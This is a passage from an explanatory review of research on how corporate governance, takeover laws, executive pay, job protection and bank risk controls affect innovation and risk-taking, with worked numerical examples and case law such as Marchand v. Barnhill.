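### Atanassov's result, step by step

Atanassov gave Karpoff and Wittry his data, so they could reproduce his estimate exactly and see what happened as they corrected it. The figures below are on the logarithmic scale he used:

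| Version of the test | Estimated effect of a business combination law on patents |
|---|---|
| Atanassov's original | −0.014 |
| Only companies whose state of incorporation they could confirm | −0.012 |
| Correcting dates and leaving out companies the laws did not cover | −0.009 |
| Allowing for other takeover laws, court rulings and lobbying | 0.000 |

The effect on citations disappeared in the same way. Patents did fall at the 25 companies that had lobbied for their laws, but a company that asks for protection may already be in trouble.

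In Karpoff and Wittry's corrected test, patents and citations fell after states passed poison pill laws, which confirm that a board may use a pill. The paper therefore did not conclude that protection has no effect. Atanassov's broader conclusion could still be right, but only if managers' extra protection came from poison pill laws rather than business combination laws. However, citations rose after states passed a different kind of takeover law. That result fits neither the view that protection reduces innovation nor the view that it has no effect, and Karpoff and Wittry had no good explanation for it.

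They also showed that the standard test for business combination laws can find effects that don't exist. In artificial data where only the older laws had any effect, the test produced a significant result in 52% of trials, compared with the roughly 10% expected by chance. On average, the estimated effect also had the wrong sign.

Legal scholars Catan and Kahan (2014) go further in *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes*, arguing that the usual anti-takeover laws add almost nothing to a company's ability to resist a bid, because its board can use a poison pill. A board can adopt one without a shareholder vote, usually within a single business day, so even a company without a pill has what lawyers call a shadow pill. Karpoff and Wittry reply that using a pill has drawbacks for managers, so the possibility that a board will adopt one does not deter every bidder.

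### When earlier laws distort the comparison

*How much should we trust staggered difference-in-differences estimates?* (Baker, Larcker and Wang, 2022) examines another flaw in the usual method, looking at finance research more widely. When states pass similar laws in different years, the method compares companies that come under a law later partly with companies already under one.

Suppose a takeover law leads the average company to produce one fewer patent than it otherwise would in the first year, two fewer in the second, three fewer in the third, and so on. State A passes the law at the end of 1985 and State B at the end of 1990. From 1986–1990 to 1991–1995, the average company's annual loss grows from zero to three patents in State B and from three to eight in State A. Compared with State A, companies in State B seem to have gained two patents a year, although the law reduced patenting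 in both states.

In *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, Baker (2025) applied newer methods that avoid this problem to Karpoff and Wittry's seven financial measures. He found little evidence that the laws had a consistent effect. In the year-by-year results, many of the differences between protected and unprotected companies had begun before the laws passed. Poison pill laws seemed at first to raise debt and overheads, but none of these effects was statistically significant in the last and strictest test. The increase in debt came closest to significance, but most theories predict that protected managers borrow less.

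Baker also found that correcting errors in the data made several of the older results look stronger. He therefore mainly faults the method of comparison. He did not test patents, so takeover laws may have affected research without affecting profits or debt.

Many researchers have used these laws, which makes chance findings more likely. Karpoff and Wittry counted 81 papers, according to a 2023 draft by Baker. If the laws had no effect on anything and each paper ran one test at the usual 5% level, about four would still report a significant effect. The true number of tests is far higher, and journals are more likely to publish significant results.

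### Which takeover results survive

Atanassov's finding on business combination laws does not hold up. The negative effect of poison pill laws remains, but other research contradicts it. Cremers, Litov and colleagues (2019), in *Shadow Pills, Visible Pill Policy, and Firm Value*, studied the poison pill laws that states passed between 1992 and 2012, after the courts had settled most of the legal questions about pills. Companies' market value relative to their assets rose by 4% to 5%, with larger gains at companies that did more research, and innovation increased. Cremers and colleagues think that protection from takeovers lets a company commit to a long-term strategy. The two results come from different periods, and neither settles the question for the other period.

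The criticisms apply less clearly to Sapra and colleagues, who counted several kinds of law and took companies' own defences into account. But if boards could already block bids with a poison pill, it is hard to see why each additional law should change research by about a tenth. Chemmanur and Tian's result does not depend on state laws. But a board that loses a vote over its poison pill can usually adopt a new one later, so some of the effect may come from managers reacting to the vote itself rather than to a greater risk of takeover.

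A later survey by Karpoff and Wittry suggests that the disagreement arises because the benefits and drawbacks of takeover defences differ between companies and change as a company ages. This fits the evidence better than the view that defences always help or always hurt, but it also makes an average effect less useful to a particular company.

### Companies that almost went public

A company that lists on a stock exchange gains access to money but faces outside investors who judge it every day. In 2010, before Facebook listed, Mark Zuckerberg said that staying private made it easier to take big risks on new products.

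Companies tend to list just after a breakthrough, when their inventions are likely to get worse anyway, so comparing a company before and after its listing does not show whether he was right. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) instead studied companies that had all filed to go public, some of which completed the listing while others withdrew and stayed private. Companies often withdraw when share prices fall in the weeks after they file, so Bernstein used changes in the Nasdaq index, which is dominated by technology companies, over the two months after each filing. He compared companies that filed in the same year, so one might have listed and a similar one withdrawn only because the market fell after the second one filed.

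This method works only if a two-month change in the market affects a company's later inventions solely through its decision to list. Bernstein checked whether Nasdaq changes outside those two months predicted later innovation, and they did not.

Bernstein's sample included nearly 2,000 technology companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003. Over the five years after listing, citations to a company's patents fell by about 40% (50% in the 2011 draft), while the number of patents did not change. New inventions also drew on a narrower range of technologies. These results suggest that listed companies moved towards safer, more conventional research.

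Bernstein (2017), in *Innovator's Dilemma*, tracked individual inventors and found that they were about 18% more likely to leave a company that listed. Those who left were more likely to start new companies, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. An employee whose shares have made them rich has less reason to stay, and an inventor at a listed company must share the profits of any breakthrough with many more investors.

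However, about 30% of listed companies' patents in the five years after listing came from companies they had acquired, and these were cited more often than the patents they produced themselves. Some of the exploration therefore moved to smaller companies, whose inventions the listed companies later bought. A fall in one company's citations may overstate the loss to the economy, especially when the inventors who left kept working elsewhere.

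Bernstein found evidence that career concerns were one cause. The drop in innovation was much larger at companies where the chief executive did not also chair the board, according to Andrews's (2013) summary for Stanford's business school. A chief executive who holds both jobs is usually better protected from investors. Advocates of oversight generally recommend separating the jobs, so this result counts against their view. But founders may be more likely to hold both jobs, and companies that still have their founders may keep their inventors for other reasons.

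Listing may also give companies the money to sell what they have already invented. *The Effects of Going Public on Firm Performance and Commercialization Strategy*, by Larrain, Phillips and colleagues, used the same kind of comparison in 16 European countries and found that companies that listed became more profitable and expanded into more countries. If citations fall mainly because companies turn to selling existing inventions, the fall need not mean that managers became timid. The section "Who controls the leading AI developers now" covers the stock listings of AI companies.

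### After an activist fund arrives

Activist hedge funds buy a minority stake in a listed company, often just over 5%, and press its managers to change strategy, return cash to shareholders or sell parts of the business. Critics see them as the clearest example of short-term pressure. In 2015 Laurence Fink, head of BlackRock, the world's largest investment manager, warned that the funds push companies to sacrifice long-term value.

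Brav, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *How does hedge fund activism reshape corporate innovation?*, identified 1,770 hedge fund campaigns between 1994 and 2007, 553 of which targeted companies with both patents and recent research spending. They matched each of these companies with an untargeted one in the same industry with similar size, profitability and recent changes in profitability. Before the campaigns, the two groups also had similar research spending and patents, although the researchers had not matched on either.

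Over the five years after a campaign began, the targets' research spending fell by about $11 million a year relative to the other companies. As a share of assets, the fall was small enough to be due to chance, partly because targets often shrink after a campaign. One plus the number of patents rose by about 16%, as did one plus the number of citations per patent. A company with one patent a year would gain about a third of a patent a year.

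Brav and colleagues traced much of the improvement to a narrower focus. Patents increased mainly at companies whose research had been spread over many fields, and mainly in the fields closest to their main business. The companies also sold more of their patents, typically ones far from their main technologies, and those patents were cited more often under their new owners. Both the inventors who stayed and those who left became more productive than their counterparts at similar companies.

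The new directors at target firms were more likely to have experience in the industry or its technology. The targets' chief executives came to own more shares and could expect to stay longer, which, under Manso's model, should make them more willing to try new things.

After activists intervened, as after buyouts and the move to independent boards, companies got more out of technologies they already knew. The research that activists cut may have included weak side projects, but also early work in new fields that had not yet produced patents.

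Activist investors and stock listings seem to have opposite effects on patent citations, but they affect different kinds of companies. The companies Bernstein studied were young and had often just made a breakthrough, whereas activists look for mature companies that may be spending too freely. Pressure to focus can help a company with too many projects and harm one whose main asset is a team working on something new.

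Activists choose their targets, and they may be good at finding companies that are about to improve. Brav and colleagues accept that they cannot show what would happen if funds picked companies at random, but they tried to separate the effect of the campaigns from the choice of target. Results were similar when managers openly fought the activist, so managers probably had not already planned these changes. Companies also improved more when a fund that already owned shares announced that it would seek to influence management than when a fund remained a passive owner. This test does not rule out good timing, because a fund might make that announcement just when it sees that change is possible.

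Another test used patents that companies had applied for before the activist arrived. The patent office takes two to three years to decide, so some approvals came shortly before the campaign and others shortly after. Share prices rose by 0.31 to 0.45 percentage points more when approval came after the campaign. Investors apparently expected the new management to make better use of the company's existing inventions. This is evidence about how companies use research, not about whether they take on riskier projects.

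## How pay and the threat of dismissal change managers' risk-taking

Boards rarely vote down projects, but they write the chief executive's contract, which sets how much of the pay comes in shares or options, when the executive can sell them, and what the company owes if the job ends early. These terms may influence risk-taking more than any vote. If Manso's model is right, contracts that tolerate early failure and reward late success should produce more innovation, as they did in the lemonade experiment. That prediction is less certain to hold for executives, who have careers and fortunes to protect.

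### How an option rewards risk

American boards raised the share of S&P 500 chief executives' pay that came in options from 19% in 1992 to 49% by 2000 (Sinagl and Wang, 2023, *Recessions, Bank Distress & Managerial Incentives to Innovate*). The holder gains when the share price rises above the option's set price and loses nothing more when it falls below.

Suppose a chief executive has options to buy 100,000 shares at $50 each and must choose between a safe plan and a risky one. The risky plan has an even chance of going well or badly, and both plans lead to the same share price on average:

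| Share price when she chooses | Plan | Share price afterwards | Value of her options | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Safe | $55 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| $50 | Risky | $80 or $30 | $3 million or nothing | $1.5 million |
| $150 | Safe | $155 | $10.5 million | $10.5 million |
| $150 | Risky | $180 or $130 | $13 million or $8 million | $10.5 million |

While the shares trade at $50, the risky plan is worth three times as much to her as the safe one. She would even prefer the safe plan's alternative if it lowered the average share price. A plan that took the shares to either $70 or $20 would cut their average price to $45, but her options would still be worth $1 million on average, twice as much as under the safe plan. Critics have blamed this kind of pay for the risks bankers took before 2008, which the section "When the losses fall on people outside the firm" covers.

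Once the shares reach $150, the risky plan no longer raises the average value of her options, and it could cost her $2.5 million. If most of her wealth is in this one company, she will probably choose the safe plan. *Can employee stock options contribute to less risk-taking?* (2019) describes how a manager's exposure to such losses could outweigh the incentive that options give her to take risks. Whether options make a manager bolder therefore depends on how far the shares have risen and what else she owns.

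Ma found in *Payout Taxation and Corporate Investment* that a 2003 cut in dividend taxes, which made managers' own shareholdings more valuable, affected innovation in two ways. It brought managers' interests closer to shareholders', which increased innovation. But it also gave managers more to lose, which pushed companies towards safer and more incremental inventions.

### Option pay and research spending

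"Vega" measures how much a manager's wealth rises when the company's share price becomes more volatile. New options have a high vega, while ordinary shares have almost none. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2006), in *Managerial incentives and risk-taking*, found that companies whose chief executives had a higher vega spent relatively more on research and less on buildings and equipment, concentrated on fewer businesses, and borrowed more. The link runs in both directions, because companies with riskier policies also tended to give their chief executives a higher vega.

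Larger risks are also not necessarily good ones. *Swinging for the fences* found that chief executives with many stock options invested more and produced more extreme results, with more big losses than big gains. Manso's contract pays managers for learning whether a new method works, whereas an option pays for any large rise in the share price, even one that follows a poor bet.

### The accounting change of 2005

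A change in American accounting rules gave researchers a better test. Until 2005, most companies recorded the cost of an option as the gap between the share price on the day they granted it and the price at which the holder could buy. An option to buy at $50 when the shares traded at $50 therefore cost nothing on paper. A new standard, FAS 123R, made companies record an estimate of the option's value. By one estimate reported in Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang's *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, this could reduce a company's reported earnings by 5% to 86%. The change made options less attractive to companies, although they were worth as much to managers as before.

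*Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking* (Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, 2012) found that options' share of chief executives' pay fell by about 17 percentage points. The companies facing the largest accounting charges cut options most, and research-heavy companies were generally no more likely than others to keep them. Companies replaced options with bonuses, restricted stock and other long-term awards, so pay still rose and fell with the share price but rewarded volatility much less. The paper found little sign that companies then took less risk.

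Mao and Zhang (2018), in *Managerial Risk-Taking Incentive and Firm Innovation*, disagreed, finding that exploratory inventions fell after the change, as did inventions related to companies' core business. Francis, Hasan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivating high-impact innovation*, also found that exploratory innovation fell. But Biggerstaff, Blank and Goldie (2019), in *Do incentives work?*, used a similar method with more recent patent data and found no decline. They attributed Mao and Zhang's result to truncation, the gap in the last years of patent data that Lerner and Seru warned about.

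The gap would create a false decline if the companies that relied most on options also had the most patents still awaiting approval. The updated patent data deserve more weight, and they don't support the idea that options drive innovation.

Carline and colleagues treated each company as a collection of businesses and estimated its combined risk from the share returns of companies that operated in only one of those industries. At companies that had relied heavily on options, this risk fell by about 8% relative to other companies. Managers opened safer lines of business with weaker growth prospects and closed riskier ones, while spending on research, equipment and acquisitions did not change significantly. Carline and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed this caution because they looked for it elsewhere. The shift looks more like fear of failure than a wish to avoid effort, since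 reorganising a company takes effort.

Evidence from the oil and gas industry also points to greater caution. Bakke, Mahmudi and colleagues (2016), in *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management*, found that companies that had paid their chief executives in options hedged much more against price swings after the change. Neither result concerns inventions, so managers may have become more careful without exploring fewer new ideas.

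The accounting change also led some companies to let existing options vest early, and a 2016 study by Ladika and Sautner linked this to a fall in investment. Executives who can sell sooner have less reason to wait for slow projects. If innovation did fall after the accounting change, the cause could therefore be either the loss of options or the earlier vesting.

### When executives can sell

Late vesting rewards late success, as Manso recommended. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) examines what chief executives do as their vesting dates approach, using 26,724 quarterly observations from 2006 to 2010. Boards had mostly set these dates years earlier, so the dates are unlikely to reflect a company's current prospects.

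Chief executives sold more shares in quarters when more of their pay vested, and investment growth slowed. A one-standard-deviation increase in vesting pay was associated with a slowdown of about $1.8 million a year in research and capital spending at the median company, or 11% of the average rate of investment. In those quarters, companies were also more likely to issue good news about expected earnings, and chief executives tended to sell shares just afterwards.

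Edmans and colleagues considered two other explanations. Boards might have timed vesting for periods when they expected few good projects, but the slowdown also appeared when the researchers counted only grants made at least two years earlier. Alternatively, executives might have been cutting waste, but then other costs should probably have fallen too, and they did not. The slowdown was generally smaller at companies with more large shareholders, who have reason to look beyond current earnings. These results don't directly show that the lost projects were good.

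Buybacks and acquisitions are easier to judge because researchers can follow the share price afterwards. In *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, Edmans, Fang and Huang (2019) found that both were more common when more of the chief executive's pay vested. When more pay vested, the shares also did better at first, but worse over the next two years for buybacks and the next four years for acquisitions.

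One example is Bazaarvoice, a software company that bought its closest competitor, PowerReviews, in June 2012. Bazaarvoice's shares rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. In January 2013 the Department of Justice sued to undo the deal and eventually succeeded, and the shares fell below $7.

These findings support Manso's emphasis on late rewards, but they cover total investment and deals, so they do not show whether the projects companies gave up were exploratory or routine. A longer vesting period only postpones the problem unless the executive has other shares that vest even later.

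### Contracts that protect the chief executive

Job security is the other part of Manso's contract. Researchers can measure it using chief executives' fixed-term contracts. Cziraki and Xu (2020) collected 3,954 of these for *CEO turnover and volatility under long-term employment contracts*. As a contract neared its end, the chief executive was more likely to leave, and departures depended more on results. Under the same chief executive, a company was riskier when more time remained on the contract.

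*CEO Contract Horizon and Innovation* comes closer to a direct test. It uses rules that limit contract length to separate the effect of a longer contract from the effect of the kind of company that offers one. As Manso's model predicts, an extra year on the contract led to higher-quality innovation, and chief executives with longer contracts put more money into exploratory research.

Golden parachutes and other severance agreements also protect managers. According to CFO magazine, researchers found that protected chief executives under particular pressure to cut research were 21 to 24 percentage points less likely to do so. Francis and colleagues found that companies with golden parachutes had more patents and citations between 1992 and 2009. The link was stronger for exploratory inventions than for refinements of existing ones.

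The evidence on parachutes is weaker than the evidence on contract length, because Francis and colleagues used the accounting change to test options, which provides little evidence about parachutes. A company that already plans ambitious research may offer a parachute to attract the chief executive it wants. Glaeser's *Investing in Innovation and CEO Termination* found evidence that innovation can lead to job security, as well as the other way round. When new tax credits encouraged companies to do more research, they became less likely to dismiss their chief executives and made their boards less independent. The companies behaved as Manso would advise.

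Protection also has drawbacks for shareholders. The legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk and two co-authors found that golden parachutes led to more takeover deals but lowered company value, according to strategy+business's *The Promise and Peril of Golden Parachutes*. Peggy Huang of Tulane University found that companies with severance agreements for their chief executives later underperformed the market, especially if the agreements promised only cash, according to the university's *Researcher says CEO severance provisions impair stock performance* (2011). Protection may still have increased innovation, but these findings suggest that any gain was too small to make up for the other effects.

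Mazouz and colleagues (2018) found more direct evidence against Manso's recommendation to combine long-term pay with protection from dismissal. Long-term pay did more for innovation at American companies facing a takeover threat, and the effect of pay in shares and options was somewhat weaker where companies had takeover defences. They concluded that protected managers shirk. Manso's model allows for this, since it predicts that the threat of dismissal can help when managers are mainly tempted to do nothing. Because the model can explain either result, testing it requires measuring which temptation is stronger, and none of these studies does so.

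*Executive Pay, Innovation, and Risk-Taking* offers a partial, theoretical answer. In its model, a chief executive who worries about dismissal may be too cautious, and severance pay corrects this. One who worries less may take too many risks and should receive restricted stock instead. Both should also have options, which encourage them to look for new ideas.

### Laws that protect employees from dismissal

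Most inventors are employees and have no golden parachute. American employers can generally dismiss workers for any reason, but since the 1970s state courts have created exceptions. The broadest is the good-faith exception, which bars employers from firing someone in bad faith, for instance to avoid paying a promised bonus. Thirteen states adopted it between 1970 and 1999, though two later dropped it.

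Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2012), in *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation*, compared companies in these states with companies elsewhere. After a state adopted the exception, patents rose by 12.2% and citations by 18.8%. The increase began about two years later and appeared only in industries that patent heavily. The increase remained when the researchers left out California and Massachusetts, which had strong protections and many patents.

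This seems to support tolerance for failure, but Acharya and colleagues explain it differently. In their model, the inventor is at risk after she succeeds, because her employer can threaten to fire her to keep more of the profit. Suppose an engineer has a one in five chance of creating a hit and earning a $1 million bonus. Her expected bonus is $200,000, but it falls to $100,000 if she thinks there is a 50% chance that the company will fire her before paying it.

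They cite a 2010 lawsuit by Jason West and Vince Zampella, who led the studio behind the video game *Modern Warfare 2*. The two claimed that their employer, Activision, had fired them weeks before it owed them royalties on a game with more than $1 billion in sales. Activision countersued, accusing them of threatening to halt production to win more control. On this account, the law helps because it lets employees trust that they will be rewarded if their work succeeds later, though an employer may still dismiss someone whose experiment failed.

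It is unclear how much the exception that seemed to increase patents restrained employers. Autor, Donohue and Schwab, in *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws*, found that it had no robust effect on employment or wages. They found that a different exception, which holds employers to implied promises of job security, reduced employment by 0.8% to 1.7%. Yet Acharya and colleagues found that this exception had no significant effect on patents once they allowed for other differences between states.

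Both results could be right if the good-faith exception matters mainly to the few employees with large rewards at stake. But states adopted the exception in different years, so the estimate may also have the flaw that Baker, Larcker and Wang described.

Evidence from other countries fits Manso's account better. In *Labor Laws and Innovation*, Acharya and colleagues found that innovation rose within countries that made dismissal harder, especially in research-heavy industries. They argued that such laws let a company promise not to punish short-run failure. But governments that change their labour laws may also change other policies that affect innovation. The result also does not separate the effect of protecting employees after failure from that of protecting them after success.

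### Chief executives who overrate their chances

Boards also choose whom to hire, and some people need less encouragement to take risks. In the earlier example, a manager facing dismissal chose a known method with a 50% chance of success over a new one with a 40% chance, although trying the new one was better for the company. A manager who wrongly believed the new method had a 60% chance would have tried it, and the company would have gained. But with the same belief, she would also try it if the true chance were 25%, and the company would then average 0.875 successes over the two periods instead of 1.0.

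*Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh, 2012) identifies overconfident chief executives by their press coverage and by whether they keep stock options after the options vest and the shares have risen. An executive who keeps them is betting that the shares will rise further, even though selling would reduce her exposure to one company. Between 1993 and 2003, companies run by overconfident chief executives spent more on research, obtained more patents and citations for the same spending, and had more volatile share prices. The extra innovation appeared only in innovative industries, and an earlier version of the paper found no sign of lower sales or profitability.

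These results hold after controlling for differences in the executives' pay, so option contracts alone do not explain them. The link also remained when Hirshleifer and colleagues left out chief executives who had recently arrived, which makes it less likely that innovative companies just hire overconfident people. Their measure may still count some well-informed executives as overconfident, because an executive may keep her options when she knows that a promising product is close to launch.

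A similar study by the economist Alberto Galasso found that overconfident chief executives boosted innovation more in competitive markets, where success is better evidence of a chief executive's ability, according to the University of Toronto Mississauga's *Overconfident CEOs boost innovation, study says*. This fits the career-concerns explanation that Aghion and colleagues favoured, since executives who expect to succeed should be keenest to prove themselves where success is the best evidence of ability.

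Hirshleifer and colleagues cite earlier research that found investors react worse to acquisitions by overconfident chief executives. Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest that these executives overestimate how well they can run a larger company. A board that hires an overconfident chief executive to encourage research may therefore need to watch her acquisitions closely.

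## When the losses fall on people outside the firm

A risky project that is good for the company can still do more harm than good overall if it can hurt customers, neighbours or taxpayers. The earlier sections did not count that harm, so they treated a board's caution as a drawback whenever it stopped a project that was good for the company.

### A launch that benefits only the company

Suppose a company is considering launching a product that has a 90% chance of earning it $100 million and a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs the company $50 million and people outside it $1 billion. On average, shareholders gain $85 million and outsiders lose $100 million. The launch therefore has an expected net loss of $15 million, but a board that faithfully serves its shareholders would approve it.

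An investor with a hundred holdings, each with one such launch, would gain about $8.5 billion in total, while outsiders would lose about $10 billion. A chief executive who protects her job by refusing her company's launch would spare outsiders an average loss of $100 million.

Courts can shift some of the losses back to the company by making it compensate the victims, but limited liability caps what victims can recover. Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but nobody can claim their savings or houses to cover the company's debts. This protection lets people invest in companies they have no time to watch. It also means that a company worth $300 million can lose no more than that, even if it owes its victims $1 billion.

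Suppose the company could first spend $20 million on tests that cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 2%:

| Average outcome, in millions of dollars | Launch now | Test, then launch |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders, if the company pays no compensation | +85 | +77 |
| Shareholders, if the company must pay victims up to its full worth of 300 | +60 | +72 |
| Everyone together | −15 | +57 |

If the company doesn't have to compensate victims, the tests leave shareholders $8 million worse off on average, so the board skips them, even though they would make everyone together $72 million better off. If the company has to pay victims everything it has, shareholders also gain from the tests. Liability can therefore lead a company to take precautions even when it could cover only about a quarter of the harm. Liability does less when no tests exist, because shareholders would still want the launch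 unless the company stood to lose more than $900 million.

### Gambling with borrowed money

Limited liability matters especially at banks, because most of the money they invest comes from depositors and lenders. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and owes $95 million, which leaves its shareholders a stake of $5 million. It makes a bet that is equally likely to gain or lose $10 million. If the bet wins, the shareholders' stake grows to $15 million. If it loses, their stake falls to zero, and the depositors, or the government that insures them, lose the other $5 million. The bet gains nothing on average, but it raises the shareholders' average stake from $5 million to $7.5 million.

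If the bank had $15 million of its shareholders' money and $85 million of debt, the shareholders would end up with either $25 million or $5 million, so the bet would gain them nothing on average. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) describes shares in an indebted company as effectively an option on its assets. Like the holder of a stock option, the shareholders keep the gains and escape the worst of the losses.

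During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, large banks lost heavily on investments tied to American mortgages, and governments in many countries had to put money into the banks. Many observers blamed weak boards. If those observers were right, banks with the kind of board that governance experts recommend should have done better.

### Banks with shareholder-friendly boards

Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, found the opposite. They compared share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 at 164 banks from 32 countries, each with more than $50 billion in assets. They scored how well each board served shareholders, using an index of its independence, committees, size and transparency. Banks with higher scores generally had lower returns during the crisis.

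Todesco reports in *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis* that the average bank's shares lost 52% during the crisis, after gaining 32% in 2006. The worst-performing quarter of banks lost 85%, after gaining 39% in 2006, compared with a 2006 gain of 26% for the best-performing quarter. Beltratti and Stulz concluded that boards had pursued policies that shareholders liked but that later turned out badly.

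Two other findings support this reading. The full study, *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), found that shareholder-friendly banks were not less risky before the crisis. In *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?*, Stulz (2012) added that these banks were closer to default in 2006, and that theory gives no reason to expect better-governed banks to take less risk. The invented bank illustrates why, since its shareholders gain from a worthless bet.

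Beltratti and Stulz (2009) pointed out in *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?*, an early version of their paper with 98 banks, that this doesn't mean good governance is bad. The risks may have looked profitable for everyone when the banks took them. Share returns also measure shareholders' losses, not the harm to outsiders. A board that makes a bank raise new capital in a crisis protects depositors and taxpayers but can push down the share price. The early version suggested that this was why banks under powerful supervisors did worse. Banks with shareholder-friendly boards also cut their lending more during the crisis, a result that concerns outsiders directly.

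Banks with more capital and more deposits, which are a steadier source of money than short-term loans, also lost less. So did banks in countries that restricted what banks could do. But Beltratti and Stulz found no evidence that banks in those countries had taken less risk beforehand, so the restrictions may have kept them out of businesses that happened to do badly.

Directors who understood finance did not prevent the losses either. Minton, Taillard and Williamson found that American banks whose directors had more financial expertise took more risk and had a higher market value before the crisis, then performed worse during it. These directors may have been good at finding the risks that the market rewarded. A survey by De Haan and Vlahu found that the wider research on bank governance and performance had reached no firm conclusion.

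### Chief executives with fortunes at stake

Some critics blamed executives' pay instead. The economist Alan Blinder compared top bankers to people flipping a coin that would make them enormously rich on heads and give them a golden parachute on tails. On this view, bankers with more of their own money invested in the bank should have been more careful.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz tested this on 95 American banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options worth $35.6 million, more than eight times a year's pay. They compared how much each chief executive stood to gain from a 1% rise in the share price with the bank's returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks where this incentive was one standard deviation larger had returns 9.6 percentage points lower. The result held when they excluded the investment banks, some of whose heads had very large stakes. James Cayne's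 stake in Bear Stearns, which collapsed in 2008, had been worth more than $1 billion.

Neither options nor large cash bonuses were associated with worse performance. The option result is less surprising given that only 12% of the options banks had granted before 2007 would have lost money if exercised at the end of 2006. Most were therefore like the options in the last section's example after the share price had risen to $150, when they no longer rewarded extra risk.

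Chief executives didn't act as if they saw the crisis coming. More than three quarters reported no sales of their shares. The average chief executive lost about $31 million on their shares by the end of 2008, and the median loss was about $5 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that these executives took risks they thought were good for shareholders and for themselves.

Executives had already taken large sums out of their banks in bonuses and share sales, so those who lost money in 2008 did not necessarily lose overall. The link was weaker when incentives were measured by the percentage of the bank the chief executive owned rather than by their dollar value. Even so, the study does not support the idea that tying bankers' interests more closely to those of shareholders would have prevented the losses. A large stake gives a chief executive a reason to avoid ruining the bank, but not to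 consider what its ruin would cost depositors or taxpayers.

### Risk officers with rank

Some banks did limit their losses, and one difference was the standing of the people who measured risk. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 American bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks, which together held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007. They combined six facts about each company into an index:

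- whether it had a chief risk officer responsible for the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's

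Four of the six concern whether a bank has a risk officer and how senior that officer is. Seniority matters because a trader whose bonus depends on a risky position has a reason to hide the danger, and a junior risk officer lacks the authority to make the trader sell. Only 40% of the companies had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, at the height of the crisis, so having one was not enough to set a bank apart. Over the whole period, the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of cases.

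Companies that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. They also had lower "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11% lower tail risk during the crisis.

Ellul and Yerramilli warned that such comparisons cannot rule out other differences between banks, so they also followed the companies from 1995 to 2010. In an average year, the shares fell by 4.7% on their worst days. With a score one standard deviation higher, they fell by about 4.4% in comparisons between different banks and about 4.1% in comparisons of the same bank over time.

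Cautious banks may choose both lower risks and stronger risk officers. Evidence from the 1998 Russian financial crisis suggests this, because the banks that lost the most did not strengthen their risk controls more than others afterwards. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of habits that never change, but a bank that becomes more careful may cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes in caution could not explain the whole link between stronger risk officers and lower risk.

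Investors gave boards little encouragement to build these controls. Banks with high scores had better share returns in the crisis but not in ordinary years. Banks with more institutional ownership also had higher tail risk, after the researchers controlled for other differences. Institutional investors may protect managers who try new products, as Aghion and colleagues argued, and still welcome risks whose losses fall partly on others.

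The studies of boards, stakes and risk officers are consistent if alignment and information have different effects. Aligning a board or chief executive with shareholders makes them want what shareholders want, which at a heavily indebted bank can include large gambles. A senior risk officer gives the board better information about those gambles and has the standing to stop them. An aligned board and a strong risk officer can coexist, and banks with more independent boards tended to have stronger risk officers.

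But when a board cares only about shareholders, a risk officer helps outsiders only if a gamble is bad for the company too. In the hypothetical launch, such a board would approve the launch even if it knew that an accident had a 10% chance and would cost outsiders $1 billion. The risk officer's information prevents harm when directors had underestimated the danger to their own company, or when their duties go beyond shareholders, as at the AI developers described in the section "Who controls the leading AI developers now".

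### The duty to look

The business judgment rule protects the decisions directors make, but some disasters follow from questions they never considered. Delaware law deals with these through a duty of oversight, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case about Caremark International. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that reports the company's central legal and safety risks to them, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness.

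Shareholders usually sue on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. The right to sue belongs to the company, which its directors control, so the shareholders must first persuade a judge that the directors could not decide impartially whether the company should sue them. Most cases fail at this stage.

In early 2015, products from the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its staff, according to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. A shareholder sued, and a lower court dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reinstated it in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019).

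The court accepted, for the purposes of the ruling, that the board had no committee on food safety. Managers reported to the board on operations but decided for themselves whether to mention food safety, according to a summary on JD Supra. The court held that this was not enough for a risk that was "essential and mission critical". A company that sells only ice cream depends on that ice cream being safe to eat. Leaving the whole subject to managers may itself be a failure of oversight, according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019).

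The case addresses the weakness that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach saw in the Israeli minutes, where directors depended on the chief executive for information. The court told directors to make sure that news about the ice cream's safety would reach them, but it did not tell them how safe the ice cream had to be.

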